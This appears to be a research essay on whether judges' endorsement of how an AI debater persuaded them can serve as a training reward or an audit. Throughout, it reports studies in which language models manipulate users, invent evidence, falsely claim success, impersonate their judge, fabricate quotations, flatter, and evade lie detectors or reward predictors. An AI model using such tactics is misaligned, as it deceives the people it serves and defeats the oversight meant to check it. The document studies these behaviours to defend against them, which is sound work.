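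In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary problems about either shopping or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. One version of the model was neutral, one secretly promoted a harmful option, and one did the same but was also given a list of established psychological tactics.

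In the shopping problems, people switched to a harmful option in 28.3% of cases after talking to the neutral version, 61.4% with the version that had a hidden aim, and 59.6% with the version that also had the list of tactics. (These figures are from the paper's results section; its abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two.) In the emotional problems, the rates were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. Adding the list made almost no difference, which suggests that researchers could plant manipulation just by giving a debater a hidden aim. They would then have to search the transcripts to find out what the debater did.

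Participants also said whether they found the model helpful, and their answers show that approval means little when people don't know what influenced them. In the shopping problems, 97.5% of those with the neutral model found it helpful, as did 86.8% of those whose model had a hidden aim. If researchers used these figures as h and f, and 30% of all changes were manipulative, 28% of the rewarded changes would be manipulative. With the figures from the emotional problems, 87.1% and 86.4%, the share would stay at about 30%. The test should do better in a real trial, because judges would first read an account of what influenced them.

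The neutral version is a poor stand-in for an honest debater because it wasn't trying to persuade anyone. Adding a model that argues honestly for a harmful option, such as a product that doesn't exist, would be awkward. Researchers could instead have an honest model and a manipulative one both recommend the good option. If people then endorsed only one model's influence, they would be reacting to its method rather than the quality of its advice.

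*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating methods from aims. In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about investing or loneliness, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In some groups the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the person depend on it. In others its hidden aim was benevolent, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping, but it had the same instructions to manipulate. The remaining groups talked to a neutral model. Half of the groups of each type had a model that tailored its replies to the person's background and personality.

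People whose model had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. Beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points across all six groups, but this figure counts movement in either direction and includes the neutral groups, so it doesn't measure how persuasive the manipulation was. After the conversation, participants rated how manipulative the model had been, then learned of any hidden aim and said whether that aim was morally wrong. Neither question measured whether they approved of how the model had influenced them.

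Researchers could use the benevolent groups to test whether judges approve of manipulation whenever it serves a good cause. If judges do, f will be much higher in those groups than in the harmful ones. Researchers would need to add models that argue honestly for the harmful and the benevolent beliefs, then ask every judge whether they endorse how their mind was changed.

Shen and colleagues also applied several existing methods of detecting manipulation to the conversations. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated with how far people's beliefs had moved, and only weakly (0.14). Asking a language model to predict the change worked better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. These predictions aren't accurate enough to replace judges, but they could help researchers choose which planted passages to try first.

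The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues come closest to providing honest and dishonest arguments for the same conclusion. When GPT-4o argued for a theory without having to be accurate, 22.8% of its checkable claims were false, compared with 5.9% when its instructions required accuracy. Researchers would need to assign people to the two versions in one experiment and add the questions about endorsement. Even then, the accurate version would be a poor model of fair argument because nearly all the theories were false. It would be easier to write a fair speech on ethical questions with good arguments on both sides.

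### Who decides what to plant

Researchers must decide what counts as manipulation before they can plant it, and the definition is disputed. Almost everyone agrees that inventing an expert is manipulative, so the trial can show whether judges reject invented experts. People disagree about whether a true and vivid story about a dying fish is manipulative, so the trial can't show whether judges are right to endorse one.

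The choice of definition can change the results a great deal, even when the judges' answers stay the same, because it determines which answers count as mistakes. Suppose judges endorse 10 of 100 changes caused by an invented expert, 60 of 100 caused by the story and 85 of 100 caused by a plain argument. Researchers who count the story as manipulation will get an f of 35% and an h of 85%. Those who count it as honest persuasion will get an f of 10% and an h of 72.5%.

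Asking more people to classify the material doesn't remove the problem. When two trained raters scored 17 of Shen and colleagues' conversations for manipulation from 1 to 5, they gave the same score only 35% of the time, although their scores tended to rise and fall together (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61). Planting only what every rater calls manipulative would limit the trial to easy cases, and f would probably be lower than in real debates.

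Good results on the clear cases show that judges read the accounts, notice serious faults and don't object to everything. That is a reason to take their answers about the vivid story seriously, but not proof that those answers are correct. Scales that are right about known weights will be right about an unknown one, but the unknown object certainly has a weight, whereas philosophers disagree about whether the story has the feature that makes the invented expert objectionable.

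Researchers should therefore calculate f and h only from cases that people with different definitions of manipulation classify the same way. For the disputed cases, they can report how often judges endorse each move without calling any answer an error. They also should not adjust the test until it gives the answers they want. If they kept rewriting the accounts until judges rejected emotional stories, the endorsement scores would reflect the researchers' definition of manipulation rather than the judges' own standards.

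### Deceiving judges and putting it right

The trial requires researchers to manipulate people on purpose, possibly about matters important to them. One safeguard is to ask people to consent to deception without telling them the details. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) told participants on the consent form that some deception was necessary and promised to explain everything at the end. Judges could similarly agree to read several debates, some of which might contain manipulation.

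Such a notice will probably make judges more suspicious of every speech, lowering both f and h. The comparison is still fair because every judge reads the same notice, but the error rates will apply only to judges who have been warned. Researchers can solve this by giving judges the same warning during training, when it will also be true.

Explaining each plant to judges right after the debate would be kinder but would change the experiment. In a study by Jones and colleagues, AI assistants gave advice on reasoning questions with definite answers. People who learned the right answer after each conversation came to trust a reliable assistant far more often than one that was always wrong (67% against 21% of the time). Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. Judges who learned which debates contained manipulation would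 likewise get better at spotting it, so their f would underestimate the f of judges in training, who get no such feedback on ethical questions. It would be better to give each judge only a few debates in one sitting and explain them all at the end.

That explanation should identify every planted passage, correct every false statement and give the judge the honest version of the debate to read. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz, which is a good way to check that people have understood. The account of influence can't replace this explanation, because it may have missed a planted passage.

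Researchers shouldn't assume that a debriefing works. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* reports little evidence on whether debriefings undo harm, even though American ethics boards require them. The fake-news study *Debriefing works* is more encouraging, because the stories' small effects on what people planned to do about their health had also disappeared a week after the debriefing. When people keep an opinion after the evidence for it has been withdrawn, as in the experiment with suicide notes, it can help to train them to recognise this tendency or to present counter-arguments, according to *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*.

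It is also unclear what a successful debriefing would achieve for a moral belief, since researchers can't tell a judge the right credence that eating fish is wrong in the way they can tell people that a news story was false. A reasonable aim is for judges who saw the manipulative version to end up, on average, with the same credence as judges who saw the honest one. Researchers should check this again a week later and offer further help to anyone still affected.

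Some manipulation is too harmful to plant. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental or physical health conditions and used only imaginary problems. Shen and colleagues avoided high-stakes topics, which they say may have led them to underestimate the effects. For the same reasons, researchers shouldn't recruit judges who are grieving for a pet to exploit their grief. They could describe the tactic to judges and ask whether they would approve of it, but the answers wouldn't show how people respond after the tactic has worked on them. The trial will therefore provide the least evidence about manipulation aimed at vulnerable people, which a debater trained to win might still discover for itself.

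## Turning endorsement into a reward for debaters

A debater in training can discover tactics that nobody planted or thought to test. Whether it keeps using them depends on how researchers turn the judge's answers into a reward.

### Four possible rewards

Let s be 1 for the debater arguing that a claim is true and −1 for the debater arguing that it is false. Multiplying the judge's change in belief by s makes it positive whenever the judge moved towards that debater's side. Researchers could then reward the debater for the whole change, for the whole change only if the endorsement score reaches 0.5, for the retained change, or for the whole change multiplied by the endorsement score.

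Suppose three debaters argue that eating farmed fish is wrong, each before a judge who starts at 0.40.

- Debater A tells a story about a dying fish because it has guessed that the judge is grieving for a pet. The judge reaches 0.75, falls back to 0.45 after reading the account of influence, and gives an e of 0.3.
- Debater B describes experiments on pain. The judge reaches 0.55, stays there and gives an e of 0.9.
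- Debater C first argues that only a cold person would keep feeling out of ethics, then tells the same story as A. The judge reaches 0.75, stays there and gives an e of 0.95, having adopted C's idea of fair persuasion.

| Reward | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw change | s(b1 − b0) | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Raw change, if endorsed | s(b1 − b0) if e ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
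| Retained change | s(b2 − b0) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Endorsement times raw change | e × s(b1 − b0) | 0.105 | 0.135 | 0.3325 |

Under raw change, A earns more than twice as much as B. The other three rules all rank B above A, which is the ranking the endorsement test is meant to produce. But C ranks first under all three, and it ties with A under raw change.

No other formula using the same four numbers would fix this. An honest debater with excellent arguments could also move a judge from 0.40 to 0.75, keep them there and receive an e of 0.95, so any such formula would give that debater and C the same reward. To tell them apart, researchers need information from outside the debate, such as how the judge rated stories aimed at someone's private life beforehand. If that rating was 0.3, researchers could use the lower of it and e, which would reduce C's reward to 0.105. But the judge's new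 standard may be an improvement, so it may be better to leave such debates out of training and have outsiders read them.

B's lead over A is also fragile. When the reward is endorsement times raw change, A overtakes B once its e passes 0.39, because a large change makes up for a lot of disapproval. When the reward is retained change, A overtakes B if its judge stays above 0.55, which could easily happen, since people often keep beliefs after learning where they came from. With the cutoff, A's reward jumps from 0 to 0.35 when e reaches 0.5. That cutoff is lenient, since 0.5 is barely above "some objection" on the questionnaire.

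Multiplying e by the retained change is probably the best simple rule. A earns 0.015, B earns 0.135 and C still earns 0.3325. A debater then earns little if the judge has dropped the belief, or keeps it but resents how they came to hold it.

### Movement in both directions, and none at all

Debaters need to earn the same reward for moving a judge in either direction, or training will favour one answer. The sign s handles part of this. But a judge who starts at 0.90 can rise by only 0.10 and can fall by 0.90, so the debater arguing against the judge's view has far more to gain. Assigning sides at random and repeating each debate with the sides swapped evens out the debaters' opportunities. It also helps to compare each speech only with others that argued the same side to judges with similar starting points.

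Because debate is zero-sum, including e in the reward also means that the losing debater loses less when the judge disapproves of how the winner won. The loser could therefore spend its last speech making the judge resent the other side. Researchers can prevent this by counting e only in the winner's reward and penalizing the loser for the full change in the judge's view, regardless of e. The game is then no longer zero-sum, but neither debater gains by making the judge resent the other.

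Sometimes a judge should not move. A judge who starts at 0.40, hears good arguments on both sides and ends at 0.40 may have thought very well, yet both debaters earn nothing. This can be a problem because training usually compares a speech with alternatives. Suppose a debater tries ten speeches. Nine are fair and leave judges where they were, while the tenth is a trick that moves judges by 0.10 and gets an e of 0.3. The trick earns 0.03 and the others earn nothing, so training makes the trick more common even though judges endorsed it only weakly.

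One remedy is to replace e with 2e − 1, which is negative whenever e is below 0.5. The trick would then receive a reward of −0.04 and become rarer. But a judge who resents being persuaded at all would penalise fair speeches too.

Paying debaters a bonus whenever the judge approves of the debate, whether or not the judge's mind changed, is riskier. Liu and colleagues trained a persuader against a simulated listener using a comparable mix of rewards, one for the final outcome and one for changes in how the listener privately answered three questions, including whether the persuader understood its worries. With a weight of 0.5 on those answers, the persuader won full agreement in 52.5% of test conversations. The rate was 35.8% with no weight on them and 30.0% with a weight of 1, even though listeners at that weight ended up feeling just as favourable. A persuader can learn to make a pleasant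 impression without achieving the result the impression was supposed to indicate. A large bonus for approval could similarly teach debaters to be agreeable rather than address the question.

### What models learn from approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that rewarding approval can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human ratings. People then had three minutes to check an answer or ten minutes to check a program.

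Training raised people's approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but barely changed how often the models were right. People also became 24.1 points more likely to accept wrong answers to the reading questions and 18.3 points more likely to accept incorrect programs. Without being told to mislead anyone, the models had learned to invent or cherry-pick supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people tended to run.

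In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model for getting a thumbs-up from simulated users. It learned, as a booking assistant, to claim that failed bookings had succeeded and, as a therapist, to encourage harmful behaviour in users who wanted encouragement. When only 2% of users would reward such behaviour, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and behaved properly with almost everyone else. A debater could likewise flatter only the judges who respond to flattery, and the average endorsement score would hardly change.

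These are older experiments with small models, and the people in them never learned how the model had persuaded them, so the results are evidence about rewards like raw change. The more recent runs that rewarded a change in the listener's belief had similar results. For example, the prosecutor models invented more evidence when their listener was hard to convince. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) also found that small models trained against one listener model became more persuasive to other listener models not used in training.

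Liu and colleagues' persuader learned to open about 80% of conversations by asking about the listener's concerns, then move on to concrete plans and requests for a commitment. This tactic is subtler than lying, and either a good doctor or a con artist might use it. None of the three questions in the persuader's reward asked whether the listener felt pressured, though Liu and colleagues suggest adding one to penalise manipulation. An endorsement score could serve that purpose, provided the listener first learned what the persuader had done.

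The closest thing to a reward for lasting changes of mind comes from charity fundraising. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) trained a system to ask simulated people for donations to Save the Children. Its reward weighted agreement at 0.4, the amount donated at 0.4 and a penalty for people changing their minds at 0.2. The penalty reduced the number of people who went back on an agreement, and donations rose slightly.

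This suggests that a persuader can learn to produce lasting commitments without becoming less persuasive. It doesn't show that the commitments were better founded, since a manipulator also wants commitments to last, and nobody told the simulated donors how the system had influenced them.

### What an opponent adds

An opponent can make it harder for a debater to win with empty tricks. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model to debate copies of itself about short stories. The judge, another language model, could see only the passages that the debaters quoted. Training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although the reward was just the judge's confidence in the debater's side. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such gain.

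The trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than before training. The lone persuader mostly repeated itself, and its speeches contained 70% fewer quoted words, though that figure is very uncertain. The debaters that did best with the original judge also did best with a different judge model (correlation of 0.98, against 0.51 for the lone persuaders). This suggests that the lone persuaders had learned quirks of one judge. Researchers could test whether endorsement also carries over to new judges by showing a debater's speeches to judges who took no part in its training. Passing would be only modest evidence of honesty, since persuasive skill learned without an opponent sometimes works on new judges too, and flattery works on many people.

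Seeing a case for each side may have helped the judge more than seeing the debaters refute each other. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, and 75% of the time after reading two one-sided cases whose writers had never seen each other's arguments.

Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports the most detailed training results so far. One copy of a model solved mathematics problems and another criticised the solutions, while a weaker model judged whether the final answers were correct. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure outcomes.

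Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

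The critic's instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited its critiques to between 50 and 150 words. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations. Carro and colleagues describe another training run in which debate improved mathematical reasoning while the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

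In an accompanying post, the DeepMind team explain that they can tolerate some of this because they intend to keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They can accept a critic that lies if the solutions improve. An ethical debate has no solution to keep, and what matters is the judge's new belief, so it is a problem if either debater misleads the judge.

Another of the DeepMind experiments suggests that honest persuasion may be hard to learn. The researchers used the answer key to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that was. This critic improved only slowly, although another trained only to classify the solutions learned to do so accurately. Knowing the right answer and getting a judge to accept it are different skills. If tricks are quicker to learn, a debater may settle on them before it finds arguments that judges would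 endorse.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested five pairs of debater and judge models on programming and logic puzzles, without any training. Debate raised the judge's macro-F1, a standard accuracy score, by about 14 to 16 points in three pairs and made almost no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism. In one failure, the critic correctly said that a program broke when its input was zero, but the judge wrongly replied that the program handled zero separately.

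Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many speeches and picking the ones that scored best. On programming questions, picking the solutions the judge liked most lowered accuracy, and adding a critic removed this effect. Also picking the strongest criticisms made almost no further difference. The method needed 52,500 calls to the debater model for each question, at a cost of about $500, but it lets researchers see what behavior a reward would encourage before anyone trains on it.

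It would be sensible to try the endorsement test on a small scale first. Researchers could have a debater write 20 versions of one speech, collect b0, b1, b2 and e from several judges for each, and read the version that each of the four rules would reward most. If the rule that multiplies endorsement by raw change gives its highest reward to a version that praises the judge's open-mindedness, they will have found an important flaw in that rule with only a few hundred questionnaires.

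All these gains came on questions with right answers, and mostly from objections the judge could check. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* lists value judgments among the tasks that may behave differently, because sound reasoning is harder to tell from arguments that only sound plausible when there is no objective answer. In an ethical debate, an opponent will probably help the judge mainly with the factual parts.

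### Asking after the judge knows more

The endorsement test relies on people giving better feedback once they know more. The best evidence for this is in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which compared two ways of training shopping assistants. In one, a language model playing the customer rated the assistant as soon as the conversation ended. In the other, the simulated customer chose a product and found out whether it met their needs before rating the assistant.

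Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the two assistants. The table shows their average ratings from 1 to 5, the share of buyers who returned what they bought, and a score for their choice. The score was −1 for a product that lacked a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
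|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning about the product | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Quality of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who returned it | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell the assistants apart at first. The assistant trained on immediate ratings had learned to tell customers what they wanted to hear, for example that a television had a feature it lacked. Training gave the other assistant no incentive to do this, because its customers would find out the truth before rating it.

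Liang and colleagues stress that the hindsight must be independent of what the assistant said. Even a wrong simulated outcome gives the assistant no reason to mislead if nothing it says can change that outcome. The account of influence must likewise be independent of what the debater says. Inaccuracies in the account add noise to the reward, but letting the debater influence it gives the debater something new to manipulate.

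A customer who ends up with the wrong television learns a fact about the television, but a judge who reads an account of influence learns only how the debate changed their mind, which is not direct evidence about the question being debated. Hindsight ratings therefore support delaying the reward until people know more, but rewarding endorsement will probably correct less, since the judge learns less.

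### What debaters could learn from an endorsement reward

The reward is meant to teach debaters to use arguments that judges still endorse after learning how they were persuaded. If judges withdraw their approval when they learn that an expert doesn't exist, a debater no longer earns reward by inventing one. It does better with real studies, and with stories whose purpose it could disclose without losing the judges' approval. The growth in quoted evidence in Arnesen and colleagues' debates shows that training can push debaters in this direction even without rewarding evidence directly.

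A belief can also survive disclosure because the debater has made it hard to dislodge. People who explain an opinion in their own words become more attached to it, even if they didn't hold it to begin with. A debater rewarded when the judge's new belief survives disclosure might learn to ask, "What would you say to someone who disagreed?" The judge would answer with reasons of their own, which an account of the debater's speech wouldn't discredit. Researchers can limit this by not letting debaters ask the judge questions, but that would also stop debaters from finding out what the judge has misunderstood.

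A debater could also learn to flatter judges about their reasoning. Suppose it tells a judge early on that they are clearly too careful to be carried away by emotion. If the account later shows that a sad story moved the judge, admitting it would mean giving up the compliment. The judge might instead insist that they weighed the story sensibly and give the process a high score. This simple trick works on both b2 and e, and a model that has learned to make listeners feel understood is close to discovering it. The trial on planted manipulation should include it as a separate tactic.

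The third target is whoever writes the account. If the author is a language model, it has to read the debater's speeches, which can contain text meant for it. The DeepMind solver that impersonated its judge shows how readily a model can learn this kind of exploit in training. A debater might write, "I have relied only on published evidence, so that you can decide for yourself," and an uncritical author might repeat it as fact. Accounts based on removal tests and reruns are safer, because a debater can't change those results by describing itself favourably.

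An account that draws on the debater's written reasoning is especially vulnerable to distortion by training. Williams and colleagues let their trained models reason privately before answering, which the models had not done during training, and found that the reasoning was heavily distorted, mostly to justify whatever training had rewarded. If the reward depended on what the reasoning revealed, training would shape the reasoning directly. The debater would probably keep using the story but stop mentioning the judge's grief in its reasoning.

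### The cost of asking people

Human judges are also slow. Arnesen and colleagues' method produced roughly 20,000 finished debates for the judge to score over two rounds of training. If a person needed half an hour to read a debate and its account and fill in the questionnaire, scoring that many would take 10,000 hours, not counting removal tests. Training on this scale therefore needs a model that predicts judges' answers from a smaller number of real questionnaires.

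Wen and colleagues' results show that a good predictor may not be enough. Their automatic reward for programs had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two people's ratings. Training with this reward still produced programs that fooled people. A predictor can be accurate on ordinary speeches and wrong about unusual ones, and training pushes debaters toward the unusual speeches that the predictor overrates. The DeepMind team suspect that strong training will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something else prevents it.

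A predictor of endorsement could reproduce the judges' blind spots and add its own. If judges tend to excuse flattery, a predictor trained on their answers will learn the same leniency. Researchers should keep collecting human scores on the debaters' latest speeches and retrain the predictor on them. If it predicts an average e of 0.85 and people give 0.60, the debaters have learned to exploit it. Using several judges with different backgrounds, or several predictors trained on different people, would also reduce the reward debaters get from exploiting a single weakness. Carro and colleagues mention a theoretical argument that diverse juries could reduce this kind of exploitation.

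### Auditing debaters without training them

Researchers could avoid many of these problems by never rewarding endorsement. They would train debaters with some other reward, then ask people in a sample of debates whether they endorse how their minds were changed, and reject any debater that scores badly. This would require far fewer people, since a few hundred careful questionnaires can be enough to estimate a debater's average score, and noise in individual scores matters less for an average. It also fits the DeepMind team's view that people would design the rules of debate and audit the results while AI systems supply the individual rewards.

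*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the main advantage with the example of finding a French speaker. If you ask people to translate a phrase and they have no reason to prepare, whoever succeeds probably speaks French. If you put up a poster offering £1,000,000 to the first person who can say a given sentence in French, the first passer-by will look up the translation, and you learn nothing about their French. Rewarding endorsement is like putting up the poster, because it gives debaters a reason to learn how to pass the test without being honest. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that training with a lie detector can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector.

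But an audit can only choose among the debaters that training produces. In the post's example, 1% of models are well behaved, and those are only twice as likely to pass as the rest. A model that passes therefore has about a 2% chance of being well behaved. If half of the models were well behaved, the same test would raise the chance to 67%. Debaters trained on raw change could easily resemble the 1% example, because that reward favours A over B. Researchers would then keep rejecting manipulative debaters without producing an honest one.

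Repeated audits also gradually become a form of training. Suppose a manipulative debater has a 10% chance of passing by luck, and researchers adjust the training and try again whenever one fails. There is an 88% chance that a manipulative debater will pass within 20 attempts. Removing debates that an automatic detector flags has a similar effect. Williams and colleagues used a model to filter harmful conversations out of their training data, and in some cases this led to subtler manipulation.

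Audits on planted manipulation may also be falsely reassuring. Wen and colleagues tested a method that reads a model's internal activity to detect misleading answers. It was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but no better than chance on models that had learned to mislead on their own. Human judges might do better, but they could have a low error rate on invented experts and still miss the manipulation that a trained debater comes up with.

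*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post about validation, argues that some measures are better used in training and others held in reserve, because what researchers leave out of training determines what they can still measure. The endorsement test has enough parts to split this way. Debaters could earn e times the retained change, calculated from the scores of judges who read the ordinary account. Researchers would hold back the outsiders' ratings, the judges' credences a week later, and the scores from judges who read an account by someone who knew where the manipulation was.

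Auditing should come first, though, because nobody yet knows how often judges endorse manipulation, and rewarding endorsement before measuring those errors would teach debaters to exploit them. If the audits go well, a small training run could follow. Researchers should watch for a growing gap between judges' endorsement and outsiders' ratings. For example, if the judges' average e rises from 0.70 to 0.90 during training while outsiders' ratings of the same speeches fall from 0.70 to 0.55, the debaters are learning to win approval they don't deserve, and researchers should stop the run and read the speeches.
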